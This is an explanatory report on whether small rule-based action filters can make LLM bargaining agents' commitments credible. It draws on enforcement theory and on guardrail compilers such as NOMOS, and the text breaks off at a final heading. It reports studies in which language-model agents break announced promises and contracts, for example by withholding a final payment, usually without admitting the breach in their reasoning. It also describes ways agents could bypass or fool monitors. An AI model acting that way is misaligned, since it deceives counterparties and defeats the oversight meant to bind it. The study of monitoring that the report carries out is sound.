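# The semantic gap between simple action filters and high-level bargaining commitments

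## What is an action filter, and what do bargaining agents commit to?

An action filter is a small rule-based program that checks each action an AI agent proposes, such as sending a price or ordering a shipment, and either allows or blocks it. Developers mostly use action filters to keep agents within company rules, but a filter can also support a bargain. The counterparty, the other side of the deal, has a reason to believe a promise without trusting the agent if it can check that the filter would block any action that breaks the promise.

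The bargaining agents in this report run on large language models, and they negotiate and carry out agreements for a person or a firm. Some of their promises, such as a price cap, concern single actions, while others concern results, the meaning of words or the agent's motives. A short list of rules can easily enforce a price cap, but it is much less clear whether it can enforce the other kinds of promises.

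### Why a believable promise helps both sides

Suppose a supplier makes a part for 70 that is worth 130 to a buyer, but the buyer must first spend 15 per unit adapting its production line. Once the buyer has adapted the line, the supplier can quote 129 and the buyer will still pay, because the 15 is already spent. A buyer who foresees this won't adapt the line, and the two lose a deal that would have gained them 45 per unit in total (130 − 15 − 70). The supplier would do better to bind itself beforehand to quote no more than 100, because the buyer could then adapt the line and still profit. At a price of 100, the supplier would gain 30 per unit and the buyer 15.

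*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) treats such failures as commitment problems and points out that better information does not solve them. Here, too, both sides know all the numbers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly, and calls it credible when others believe the actor will follow through.

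Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "soft" and "hard" ways to bind an agent. A soft device, such as a contractual penalty, changes what the agent gains from each option, while a hard device removes options. An action filter is a hard device because it makes a quote of 129 impossible. Commitments can also be conditional, which makes them harder to build but much more useful. A filter can handle simple conditions. For example, the cap might lapse when the buyer is more than thirty days late with a payment, as long as payments are on record. Commitment devices can also make a threat as believable as a promise, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these devices may encourage extortion.

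### Why the agent's own word is weak evidence

Without such a device, the buyer has only the agent's statement that it will stay under 100, and experiments give little reason to rely on that statement. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play one-shot games in which each player publicly announces a move and then privately chooses one. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios on average, and most of them usually did so without acknowledging in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The result is weaker evidence because the experimenters assigned the announcements, and a model may take an assigned announcement less seriously than one it chose itself.

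*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation closer to real trade, in which a supplier and a customer perform a supply contract over eleven weeks of alternating payment and production. Three recent models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) played against a scripted partner that kept the contract for as long as they did. The models broke the contract in 16 to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. The rate was highest for GPT-5.6 Sol as customer, which typically withheld the last payment once all the goods had arrived. The rate was no lower for contracts that were easier to keep.

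These contracts were also ready-made, and the models were simply told to maximise utility. When Sajja and colleagues instead told the agents not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1%. A well-instructed agent may therefore be fairly reliable, but the buyer does not write the supplier's instructions and usually cannot read them.

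The policy is the learned system, usually a neural network, that chooses the agent's actions. A buyer could inspect it, but its behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them what it will quote in an unfamiliar negotiation. A component is opaque if inspecting it does not reveal how it will decide on a new input. Opacity differs from secrecy, because the policy would remain opaque even if the supplier published every weight. A ten-line pricing rule can be secret without being opaque, since anyone given access to it could understand it.

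Hammond and colleagues discuss agents that establish trust by reading each other's code, and note that the idea has yet to find practical applications. They also raise the possibility of running an agent on many test inputs before dealing with it. The buyer would then learn how often the agent kept its promise in the tests, but the tests may not include the case that worries the buyer, where breaking the promise is unusually profitable.

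### How the filter works

A filter avoids the problem because it does not examine the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) develops such a filter, called a "shield", for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses, or lets it choose freely and corrects the choice only if it would violate a written specification. Because the shield works only with the learner's inputs and outputs, its guarantee does not depend on how the learner works inside.

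Most filters for language-model agents check an action after the agent has chosen it. For example, a supplier's agent might decide to quote 112 per unit for 400 units. Its policy produces a tool call, a structured request to outside software, to send that quote. Before the quote reaches the buyer, the filter adds the proposed call to the trace, the recorded sequence of events in this run, and tests every rule against the extended trace. Each rule tests a predicate, a yes-or-no condition such as "price above 100". Here the condition holds, so the filter blocks the call. *Soteria* (2026) describes a monitor that works in this order and also checks the tool's result after an allowed call. The filter needs the trace for rules that depend on earlier events, such as a limit of two price rises a month.

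The facts a filter relies on matter as much as its rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that takes facts only from real tool results and what the user has said, never from the model's own claims. Otherwise, the supplier's agent could escape the conditional price cap by claiming that the buyer had paid late.

Designs differ in what happens after a block. *MENTOR* (2026) returns the clause the agent would have broken and suggests a call that the rules permit. A stricter filter could replace the 112 with 100 and send the quote itself. *Agentao* (2026) adds an outcome between allowing and denying, which is to ask for confirmation. A buyer should look closely at this last option, because if someone at the supplier's office can approve the 112, the cap binds only the agent, not the firm.

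### What a counterparty can check

Yu and colleagues tested their filter on a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The agent ran on a 26-billion-parameter model and had the airline's written policy in its instructions, but 66.3% of the calls it made to change records broke that policy (36.8% on a laxer reading of the clause about user confirmation). With a ten-rule filter, the share fell to 2.6%. In a retail setting, it fell from 30.8% to 6.9% with a five-rule filter. These are a company's own figures, and they cover only the clauses that the benchmark's reference version encodes.

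The filter appeals to a counterparty because it has only ten rules, while the model has 26 billion weights. The buyer's engineer can read the rules in an afternoon, test them by hand on odd cases, and work out what the filter will do with a quote nobody has made before. Yu and colleagues restate the old computer security principle that a protection mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify.

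Reading the rules doesn't help the buyer if the supplier runs different ones or if some actions bypass the filter. The buyer therefore has to consider the whole wrapper (the filter and anything it relies on) and the trusted base (everything that must work correctly for the commitment to hold). For the price cap, the trusted base includes the rules, the program that evaluates them, the record of facts, the channel through which every quote must pass, and the underlying machine.

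*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) shows how an outsider can check part of this. The developer runs the agent and a public guardrail inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a computer whose hardware or cloud host signs a statement of which code was running. The user compares the fingerprint in that statement with the fingerprint of the published guardrail, while the agent stays private. In the paper's tests, the check exposed every attempt to tamper with the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response, and it increased waiting time by about a third.

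Jin and colleagues insist that this proves only that the guardrail ran. Their guardrails were language-model systems with sizeable error rates, and a dishonest developer could search for inputs that fool them. A rule that only compares a price with 100 is far harder to fool, which is another advantage of small rules. The developer must still make sure that the agent cannot bypass the guardrail from inside the protected area, for example by running its own commands there.

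An agent can also make a commitment through a smart contract, which is a program on a shared public ledger. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that the other agent can then verify the commitment directly. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists such devices among its controls for agents that deal with each other across organisations. Chan and colleagues add that when an agreement depends on facts in the physical world, the contract cannot work without a reliable digital connection to those facts.

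### Four promises from a supplier

Suppose the supplier's agent from the example above promises the buyer's agent that it will never quote above 100 per unit, that the buyer's stock of the part will not fall below 50 units, that it will not mislead the buyer about how much the supplier can produce, and that it will not delay deliveries to extract a higher price.

These commitments fall into four levels. An action-level commitment is about what the agent does, an outcome-level commitment is about what results, a meaning-level commitment is about what the agent's words convey, and an intention-level commitment is about why the agent acts. Suppose the filter receives every quote, message and shipping order that the supplier's agent proposes, every result that the agent's tools return, and every order, payment and message from the buyer.

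| Promise | Level | Events in the trace | What breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quote above 100 | Action | Each quote, before it goes out | A quote with a price above 100 |
| Buyer's stock stays at 50 or more | Outcome | Orders, shipping instructions, the carrier's confirmations | A count of 49 or fewer in the buyer's warehouse |
| No misleading about capacity | Meaning | The text of each message, and any production figures the agent has looked up | A false belief about capacity that the messages gave the buyer |
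| No delay to extract a higher price | Intention | Delivery dates, changes to them, later quotes and fees | A delay made for the sake of the price |

Breaking the price cap produces an event in the trace, unlike breaking the commitments in the other rows. Suppose the supplier ships 200 units on Monday and the carrier confirms delivery on Tuesday. By Friday, the buyer's factory has run an extra shift and 45 units remain. The trace records the shipment and the confirmation, but not the remaining stock.

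Suppose the agent writes that the plant can make 1,000 units a week. This is true, but other customers have already reserved 600 of them. The filter receives the agent's exact sentence, and it also has the reservation figure if the agent looked up the order book.

An agent might also move a delivery from 3 March to 10 March, then offer express handling for an extra fee two days later. A supplier with a broken machine could produce the same entries. In the simulation by Sajja and colleagues, a preliminary, language-model-assisted analysis of the agents' written reasoning classed 55.6% of the suppliers' breaches as deliberate, though the others also broke the contract.

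The semantic gap is the distance between what a checker can compute from the events it receives and what the commitment requires. Sajja and colleagues represent a contract as a function C that assigns 1 to a run that keeps the contract and 0 to one that breaks it. Let τ be everything that happens in a run, including what the buyer comes to believe and why the supplier acts, and let h(τ) be the part of it that reaches the trace. A filter computes a verdict F(h(τ)). There is no gap when F(h(τ)) = C(τ) for every possible run. A one-line rule meets this condition for the price cap. Where the condition fails, the filter passes some breaches, blocks some compliant conduct, or both.

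Once the buyer has adapted its production line and the cap is in force, the supplier's agent can let deliveries slip and then sell express handling at 25 per unit on a separate invoice. The buyer pays, because 125 is still less than 130, but loses 10 on every unit (130 − 125 − 15). Every quote was within the cap, so the filter was right to pass them all. If the buyer redrafted the cap to include fees, the supplier could hold out for a longer contract instead. The buyer wants a production line that keeps running at a bearable cost, and the promises about stock and delay match that goal much more closely than the price cap does.

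Rule sets from other settings can make the problem look smaller than it is. *PROBE* (2026), a study of a flight-booking assistant, checks sixteen of its twenty policies with fixed predicates and needs a judgement about meaning for only four. The sixteen include pricing in US dollars only, passenger limits and advance-booking windows, which a program can test against the proposed call and the database, much as it tests the price cap. For the buyer, the proportions are closer to the reverse. A learned model could judge the promises that the rules miss, but this would put an opaque component back into the wrapper.

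## What can a small checker enforce in principle?

Whether the buyer needs a learned model depends on why the rules fail. A filter may lack a fact it needs, it may have all the facts when nobody can write a short rule for them, or it may compute the right verdict but be unable to prevent the breach. Computer security researchers worked out most of these limits long before language-model agents existed, and several of their results hold for checkers of any size that work from the events of a run.

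### Promises a monitor can keep by halting

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when its next step would break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system controls work this way. The monitor has information only about the program's steps so far and the step it is about to take, not about later steps or what the program would have done in other circumstances.

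Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which informally are promises that nothing bad will happen. Let P be the set of traces that keep the promise. Write t[..i] for the first i events of a trace t, and t[..i]u for those events followed by some continuation u. Then P is a safety property if, for every trace t,

t ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every u, t[..i]u ∉ P.

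In words, every trace that breaks the promise does so after finitely many events, and no later event can undo the violation. The price cap fits this definition. Once the agent quotes 112, the promise "no quote above 100" stays broken, even if the agent offers a discount an hour later.

The proof uses three limits on the monitor. It evaluates each run separately, so the promise must be a condition on individual runs. A run could end at any moment, so the monitor must reject a bad beginning even if later events could correct it. Any rejection must also come after finitely many events.

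A promise to act is much harder to enforce than a promise to refrain. "The goods will leave at some point after the buyer pays" is not a safety property, because however long the buyer has waited, the goods could still leave later. Schneider discusses a seller who has taken payment for a service. A monitor can block everything the seller tries to do except provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

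A deadline makes the promise a safety property, because the breach can't be undone once the deadline has passed. Yet a monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce the deadline, because time keeps passing after the program stops. Schneider notes that this difficulty disappears if the policy counts the program's steps instead of seconds, since the monitor can then stop the program before the last permitted step. This would not help the buyer. A filter could satisfy the promise "the goods leave within ten steps" by freezing the supplier's agent after the ninth step, and the goods would never arrive.

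Schneider's analysis has two further consequences for anyone drafting rules. First, several monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so the parties can add rules one at a time. Second, a monitor that enforces a stricter promise also enforces the looser one. A cap of 95 guarantees that no quote exceeds 100, but it also blocks quotes of 98, which the looser promise allows. A filter that blocks everything would satisfy any safety property that an idle agent satisfies. Later researchers therefore want a monitor to be both sound, meaning that whatever it lets out keeps the promise, and transparent, meaning that it leaves compliant runs unchanged. The buyer mostly cares about soundness, but the supplier won't install a filter that isn't reasonably transparent.

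### Monitors that hold back or add actions

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) examines what a monitor gains if it can do more than halt a program. The paper's edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress actions the program attempts and insert others.

Suppose the supplier promises that every delivery date it offers will be followed by a reservation in its production plan. The promise is broken between the offer and the reservation, but the reservation repairs it, so the promise is not a safety property. An edit automaton can still enforce it by withholding the offer, letting the agent continue as if the offer had been sent, and releasing the offer and the reservation together once the agent makes the reservation. The buyer never receives an offer that has no reservation.

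Ligatti and colleagues proved that this technique works for what they call infinite renewal properties, under mild conditions such as that a program can decide whether a finite trace complies. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The class includes all safety properties and many transaction-like promises, where each deal is incomplete for a while and then complete.

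Some ordinary promises fall outside it, such as "every order the supplier accepts will eventually ship". If the supplier ships every order but always accepts the next one before the last has left, the order book is never clear after the first acceptance. An automaton that waits for a clear book would hold everything back for ever.

Holding an action back also works only if nobody outside needs to receive it in the meantime. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then decide whether the message should have gone out. This is a serious limit in bargaining, where most actions are messages meant to get an answer from the other side. A short delay is still feasible. In *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026), a guardrail checks each piece of text as a language model produces it, before releasing it, and can suppress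 the piece that would complete a forbidden sequence.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, works out the consequences for agents whose tool calls are irreversible. A rule might require that every payment eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment until the confirmation came, but a filter that must immediately allow or block an irreversible payment risks either allowing one that is never confirmed or blocking one that would have been confirmed.

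Ray proves that such filters enforce exactly the safety properties that their rule language can express, assuming the predicates in the rules return correct answers. Letting the filter substitute another action does not let it enforce any others, so replacing a quote of 112 with 100 is only a convenience for the supplier.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about predicates. One of Ray's examples is a rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. The theorem covers this rule only if something can reliably detect whether a text contains personal data, and in practice the detector is a model that can make mistakes.

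Richer rule languages are also harder to analyze. If the rules can use two counters that go up and down and can test them for zero, then no program can determine, for every possible rule set, whether the rules would ever block anything. Rules that only keep simple running totals for each customer, as spending caps and quotas do, can still be analyzed automatically. A buyer who wants to know what the supplier's rules do therefore has good reason to insist on a more limited language.

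### A price cap and a five-day deadline

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes Schneider's point about the clock precise by dividing events into those a monitor can prevent, which it calls controllable, and those a monitor can only observe. The supplier's filter can prevent quotes, messages and shipping orders, but it can only observe deposits from the buyer, confirmations from the carrier and the passing of midnight.

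In this setting a promise is enforceable if an empty trace keeps it, a program can decide which finite traces are still acceptable, and every breach becomes irreparable at an event that the monitor could have prevented. The last condition is the main one, and it tightens the definition of safety. Basin and colleagues illustrate it with a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure. The monitor controls neither failures nor time, but it can enforce the rule because only a login can breach it, and the monitor can prevent logins. It cannot enforce a rule that every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, because that rule is breached by a tick of the clock, which the monitor cannot prevent.

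Suppose the supplier promises "no quote above 100, and goods leave within five days of a deposit". A small automaton can track this. It starts in a state where nothing is owed, moves to day 0 when a deposit arrives, and advances one day each midnight until the goods leave. To keep the table short, assume the buyer never pays a second deposit while goods are owed. With several open orders, the filter would keep a separate count for each.

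| State | Quote of 100 or less | Quote above 100 | Deposit | Goods leave | Midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Allow | Block | Move to day 0 | Allow | No change |
| Day 0 to day 4 | Allow | Block | Does not occur | Allow, nothing owed | Move to next day |
| Day 5 | Allow | Block | Does not occur | Allow, nothing owed | Promise broken |

Say the deposit arrives on 3 March, and the automaton moves to day 0. That afternoon the agent proposes a quote of 112 for the next batch. The filter blocks it, and the state does not change. The agent then proposes 98, which the filter allows. After five midnights, on the morning of 8 March, the automaton is on day 5. If the agent sends the goods that day, it owes nothing more. Otherwise, it breaks the promise at the next midnight.

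The filter has had the right state at every moment, and a one-line rule computes the correct verdict. There is therefore no semantic gap, provided that the records of deposits and departures are accurate. But at that last midnight there is no proposed action to block. In Basin and colleagues' proof, the filter must accept a deposit followed by five midnights, because that trace still keeps the promise. It cannot prevent a sixth midnight, so it must also accept the longer trace, which breaks the promise. On day 5 the filter could block every action except shipping, but the agent could still do nothing, like Schneider's seller.

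The filter therefore has to be able to ship the goods itself. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) describes a monitor that can take this kind of action. The monitor is for software that must comply with the European Union's data protection law, which contains duties to act (such as erasing data) as well as prohibitions. The paper marks each type of event as observable, suppressable or causable, and the monitor can issue commands without waiting for the program to propose something. In the supplier's case, quotes need to be suppressable and shipments causable. The filter then gets one more rule, which is to send the shipping order if the goods have not left by 18:00 on day 5.

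Hublet and colleagues add a requirement that is often hard to meet. The surrounding system must report every relevant event and carry out the filter's commands to suppress or cause events. For the buyer, this means that the warehouse must accept orders from the filter, and the filter must have the credentials to place them. The warehouse must also have stock. On 7 March the agent could sell the last units to another customer without breaking either half of the promise, and the order at 18:00 the next day could then not be filled. To prevent this, the filter would have to block the earlier sale, which requires a model of how stock moves. Many shields rely on a model of this kind.

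A filter that can ship is also riskier for its owner than one that can only block. If someone forges a deposit record, a filter that only blocks may lose the supplier a sale, while one that ships will send out goods nobody has paid for. The supplier will want stronger guarantees about the records before agreeing to a filter that ships, which makes the trusted base larger for both sides.

Current tools for language-model agents mostly work by blocking actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rule systems that block, log or redirect an action once the agent has proposed it. It describes runtime monitors as the most practical option with demonstrated safety gains, but notes that their guarantees reach only one step or a few steps ahead. A one-step guarantee does not rule out a breach that consists of doing nothing for five days.

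For some rules, the parties can find out in advance whether a filter can enforce them. Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide this for any rule that a finite automaton expresses, though it may need a lot of computation when the automaton is large. No program can decide it for every rule expressed by an automaton with an unlimited stack. Hublet and colleagues have a tool that recognises many enforceable rules in a more expressive logic. The buyer's engineer could run such a check before the parties sign and learn that the deadline needs a filter with access to the warehouse.

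### Promises about more than one run

All the promises so far concern a single run. Suppose the buyer's agent mentions that the buyer's backup plant has closed. The supplier promises not to let this affect its prices, and its agent then quotes 98, which is under the cap. Whether the quote keeps the new promise depends on what the agent would have quoted without the news.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) formalises such promises. Let T be the set of all traces that a system could produce. An ordinary promise P is a set of allowed traces, and the system keeps it if T ⊆ P. A hyperproperty H is a set of sets of traces, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ H. Whether the system satisfies H depends on all the traces it could produce, so the same trace may be acceptable in one system and part of a breach in another.

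Suppose supplier agent A quotes 98 whatever it hears about the backup plant, while agent B quotes 98 if it hears that the plant has closed and 90 otherwise. A keeps the promise and B breaks it. If the buyer has mentioned the closure, both agents produce the same trace, with the same message and a quote of 98. A checker that receives only this trace therefore cannot return "kept" for A and "broken" for B.

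Two traces can reveal the breach. Running B once with the news and once without it, with every other input identical, would show the difference of 8. Clarkson and Schneider define a class of hyperproperties, called k-safety, for which at most k finite traces are enough to show a breach. They prove that checking such a hyperproperty on one system is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system running side by side. A checker with access to a second copy of the supplier's agent could withhold the news from that copy and compare the quotes.

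This would be a fairly strong test, but it has practical weaknesses. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so agent A might quote 98 in one run and 90 in another for reasons unrelated to the plant. The checker would need many paired runs to tell a policy from chance. Matching quotes would not prove much, because the agent might react to a detail the test left unchanged. The supplier also has to let someone run a copy of its agent, which is a much bigger concession than letting the buyer read ten rules.

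For other hyperproperties, no finite number of runs can establish a breach. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a limit on the mean response time over all of a system's runs. Enough quick runs could bring the mean back down, however slow the earlier ones were. A supplier's promise that "deliveries take three days on average" has the same problem if it specifies no period. If it covers only the next twenty orders, a single long trace contains everything needed to check it. Threats also involve a comparison between runs, since they concern what the supplier would do if the buyer refused.

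A small filter can sometimes enforce a stricter promise that implies the hyperproperty. Schneider observes that monitors said to stop the flow of information actually work this way. For example, one automaton he describes stops a program from sending anything once it has read a file. The supplier's filter could likewise stop the agent from quoting once it has received the news about the plant. That would keep the news out of the price, but it would also stop agent A from quoting, even though agent A would have ignored the news.

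### Missing information and missing rules

The argument about agents A and B does not depend on prices or plants. As before, τ is the full history of a run, h(τ) its trace, C(τ) the true verdict (1 for kept, 0 for broken) and F the checker. Suppose there are two histories τ₁ and τ₂ with

h(τ₁) = h(τ₂), C(τ₁) = 1 and C(τ₂) = 0.

Since F receives only the trace, F(h(τ₁)) = F(h(τ₂)). If this value is 1, the checker wrongly accepts the breach τ₂. If it is 0, the checker wrongly rejects the compliant run τ₁. For A and B, the history includes the system that produced the trace.

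The proof does not limit the size of F, so it covers both a ten-line program and a neural network with a trillion weights. Adding randomness does not help, because if the checker outputs 1 with probability q on this trace, it errs with probability 1 − q on τ₁ and q on τ₂, and these probabilities sum to 1.

For example, a checker for the promise to keep at least 50 units in the buyer's warehouse receives the same trace whether 60 units remain on Friday or 45. Suppose the buyer's records show that 20% of the weeks with that trace ended below 50. A checker that always reports "kept" is then wrong in 20% of those weeks, and no checker with the same trace can have a lower overall error rate. A checker that always reports a breach catches every breach but is wrong in the other 80%.

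Ray states a more general version, which draws on classical statistics. For a given rate of missed breaches, the rate of false alarms has a minimum that no rule or combination of models using the same information can get below. Only more information can lower that minimum, and not all additional information does. The theorem assumes that the filter's own decisions do not change the information it receives.

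The difficulty Schneider identifies with promises about the future has the same source. Three days after a deposit, the trace so far is the same whether the supplier ships the goods the next day or never ships them. A monitor that had to judge the supplier's conduct at that point would be wrong in one of the two cases.

Now suppose that no such pair of histories exists. Then all histories with the same trace x have the same verdict, and we can define G(x) as that verdict. This gives G(h(τ)) = C(τ) for every run, so a correct checker exists, though it may have to be an enormous table that lists each trace with its verdict rather than a short rule.

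A small checker can therefore fail for two reasons. The first is missing information, where two histories with different verdicts produce the same trace. The second is a missing rule, where the trace determines the verdict but no short rule computes it. A learned classifier can help with a missing rule because it can approximate G from examples without anyone writing G down. When information is missing, there is no G to approximate, so the classifier can only guess, at best based on how often each verdict has accompanied that trace in the past.

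An experiment by Ray shows both effects in language models. Ray took 123 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow instructions planted by attackers, and made two versions of each, with the same call and the same instruction text. In one version the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from the output of an untrusted tool, which made the call unauthorised. A judge that receives only the call must give both versions the same score, so it can do no better than chance. When the context revealed where the instruction came from, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher score in 96.7% of pairs, counting ties as half. The figure was 56.1% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 50% for one with half a billion.

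A bigger model would have gained nothing without the source of the instruction, and even with the source, the judge had to be good enough to use it. Ray points out that the test isolates sensitivity to the source and does not measure accuracy in real use. A learned judge may also be unnecessary here, because a one-line rule could separate all the pairs if the trace recorded the source in a separate field. Similarly, once the trace includes a reliable count from the buyer's warehouse, the stock promise can be checked with a rule that the count is 50 or more.

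Showing that a filter lacks information requires comparing whole traces, not just the predicates its current rules test. Schneider warns that a rule against sending messages works only if its predicate covers every way of sending one, however obscure. If the supplier's agent writes "a hundred and twelve each" in the body of an email, a filter that tests only the price field of formal quotes will miss it. The price is in the trace, so better rules or a classifier could catch it. If the agent instead quotes the price in a phone call that bypasses the filter, the price is not in the trace and no classifier will find it there.

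The promise not to mislead the buyer about capacity involves both problems. If the agent has looked up the order book, the trace contains the most important facts, which are the agent's claim and the reservations. There is no short rule for deciding when a true sentence misleads, though a classifier might do this reasonably well. But the trace does not contain the buyer's beliefs. The same sentence would not mislead a buyer who already knew about the reservations, and the classifier would have to guess whether this buyer knew.

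The classifier has less evidence in the case of the delayed delivery, because a delay followed by an offer of express handling leaves the same entries whether the supplier has a broken machine or is delaying on purpose to get more money. A classifier trained on past disputes could learn that this pattern is usually deliberate, but it would then flag every supplier with a broken machine who offers express handling. More training on disputes of the same kind would not fix this. A maintenance log from the plant could help, at least in cases where the machine was running all along.

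## How much of a written policy can be turned into rules?

Firms that use customer-service agents give them long written policies about refunds, bookings and payments. Several research teams have tried to turn such documents into filter rules, and their results roughly indicate how many ordinary sentences a small checker can enforce. Like the PROBE study's results on flight-booking policies, they probably overstate how well the method would work for bargaining, because the firm's database holds the facts that decide most cases.

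### From a sentence to a rule

The most detailed results come from NOMOS, the system behind the ten-rule airline filter. A NOMOS rule has five parts: an identifier, a type, the tools it guards, a predicate, and the written policy sentence it should enforce. A prohibition blocks a guarded call while its predicate holds, and a precondition blocks the call until its predicate holds. If a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call but a prohibition lets it through, so Yu and colleagues prefer preconditions for sentences about consent and authorisation.

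For example, the airline's written policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". NOMOS turns it into a prohibition on calling the tool that changes a reservation's flights, with the predicate "cabin is basic economy".

People first prepare a total of 34 predicates for the airline, retail and telecom settings and write a small program to evaluate each one. A language model then goes through the written policy five times, picking the predicate and the tools for each rule from fixed lists, and the compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the passes produce. A sentence can become a rule only if someone has prepared a predicate for it. Once the rules exist, the filter doesn't use a language model.

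The filter ignores the agent's own claims, so consent has to come from the user's messages. Each "yes" covers only one attempt to change the database. In one run, a booking failed because of badly formatted data, and the filter blocked the agent's second attempt because the first had used up the user's consent. This is strict, but a retry may differ from what the user approved.

The model often proposes rules that are unusable as written. For example, the shop's written policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation, but the model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication. NOMOS catches such faults by comparing each rule with the published list of tools and their inputs. In a test with all these checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could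 never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same kinds of mistakes.

Other compilers also work well but miss some cases. FORGE uses a language model to translate a written policy into a logic language, and people review the result. Yu and colleagues report that it raised success on six selected customer-service tasks from 58% to 98%. In tests with embodied agents, rules that a language model wrote for AgentSpec, another rule system, had a precision of about 96% and a recall of about 71%. They were seldom wrong when they flagged something, but they missed almost three in ten of the cases they should have flagged.

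### What the fall in violations measures

Under NOMOS, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop, but these figures count only breaches of encoded clauses, 16 from the airline's written policy and 11 from the shop's. The team translated these clauses by hand into a separate reference set to avoid measuring the filter with its own rules. An agent could break any other clause in every call without changing the figures.

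In the retail test, Yu and colleagues first measured a breach rate of 3.3% with the filter. An audit then found that the reference set had missed breaches of two clauses, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for the same item. When the team added a reference rule for each, the measured rate on the same recorded calls rose to 6.9%, because the filter had no rule for either clause.

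Other clauses are in neither set. The compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline's written policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the shop's. In the audit, a language model checked a sample of 160 calls against the full written policy. It flagged 14 of them under clauses that the reference set lacks, for instance because the agent had not recomputed a price.

A single rule, which requires the agent to get an explicit "yes" before changing anything, accounts for 61% of the filter's blocks in the airline setting and 84% in the retail setting. A filter can check this rule easily because the user's "yes" is an event in the trace. But the same sentence of the written policy also requires the agent to list the details of the action before asking. The reference set leaves out that requirement because the team considers it impossible for a program to check, so a "yes" to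 a vague or misleading summary would count as consent.

A filter can also lower a violation rate by stopping the agent from doing much. The airline agent made 116 changes with the filter and 353 without it, though it completed 47.6% of its tasks with the filter and 39.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The violation rate fell less in the retail setting, but inactivity does not explain the drop, because the agent made almost as many changes with the filter (582) as without it (611) and its success rate barely changed.

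### Where a rule and its sentence come apart

The basic-economy rule blocks too much, although it looks like a faithful translation. The same tool changes both flights and cabins, and the written policy lets a basic-economy passenger upgrade the cabin while keeping the same flights. In a sample of the filter's refusals, all 15 under this rule blocked attempts to change only the cabin, and the team classed four of those refusals as plainly wrong. The hand-written reference set contains the same mistake, so all 228 of the filter's airline refusals agreed with it when the team compared the two rule sets.

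A telecom rule, which the team compiled only during development, went wrong more badly. The written policy told the agent to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler instead banned sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, the only time anyone should send one. The rule named real tools and a real predicate, so it passed every automatic check. The team found the fault by replaying the rule over recorded conversations in which an agent without a filter had completed its task. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations. The same predicate, attached to the tool that restores a suspended phone line, refused none of the 44 calls to that tool.

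Replaying successful conversations exposes rules that are too strict, but rules that are too weak go unnoticed because they refuse nothing. One such rule appeared in AgentDojo, the benchmark with instructions planted by attackers. The written policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the account holder had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule instead tested a predicate called "action requested by user", which mostly looks for a verb of change, such as "update" or "pay", anywhere in the user's messages. This user had asked for an email, so the filter let the agent create an event the user had never mentioned. In another run, the filter refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because the predicate did not cover that verb. A second compilation of the same policy produced a stricter calendar rule that would have worked, so the outcome depended partly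 on chance.

A predicate that tests whether the user named a file caused a similar accident. One user's request contained a numbered list and asked the agent to delete file 11. The filter blocked that deletion, then treated the list number 1 as a mention of file 1 and let the agent delete file 1 instead.

In another case, the rule matched the sentence it came from, but the result was still bad. The written policy forbade sending passport and card details to any address the account holder had not named. The account holder had named an address for an ordinary email, and the agent sent the passport and card numbers there. The policy permitted this, although the account holder had never wanted the details sent. A better compiler would not have prevented this, because the error was in the policy's wording.

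These cases weaken the claim that a buyer can understand a filter by reading ten rules. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic checks do not establish that a predicate means what the clause means. The company publishes every rule but keeps the programs that evaluate the predicates private. A buyer in that position would be relying on the predicates' names. Suppose the supplier's filter forbids changing a delivery date unless "buyer agreed" is true. That rule gives the buyer little protection if the program that evaluates "buyer agreed" accepts any message containing the word "fine". The buyer needs access to that program too, or at least a way to test it on awkward messages.

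### The cost to legitimate work

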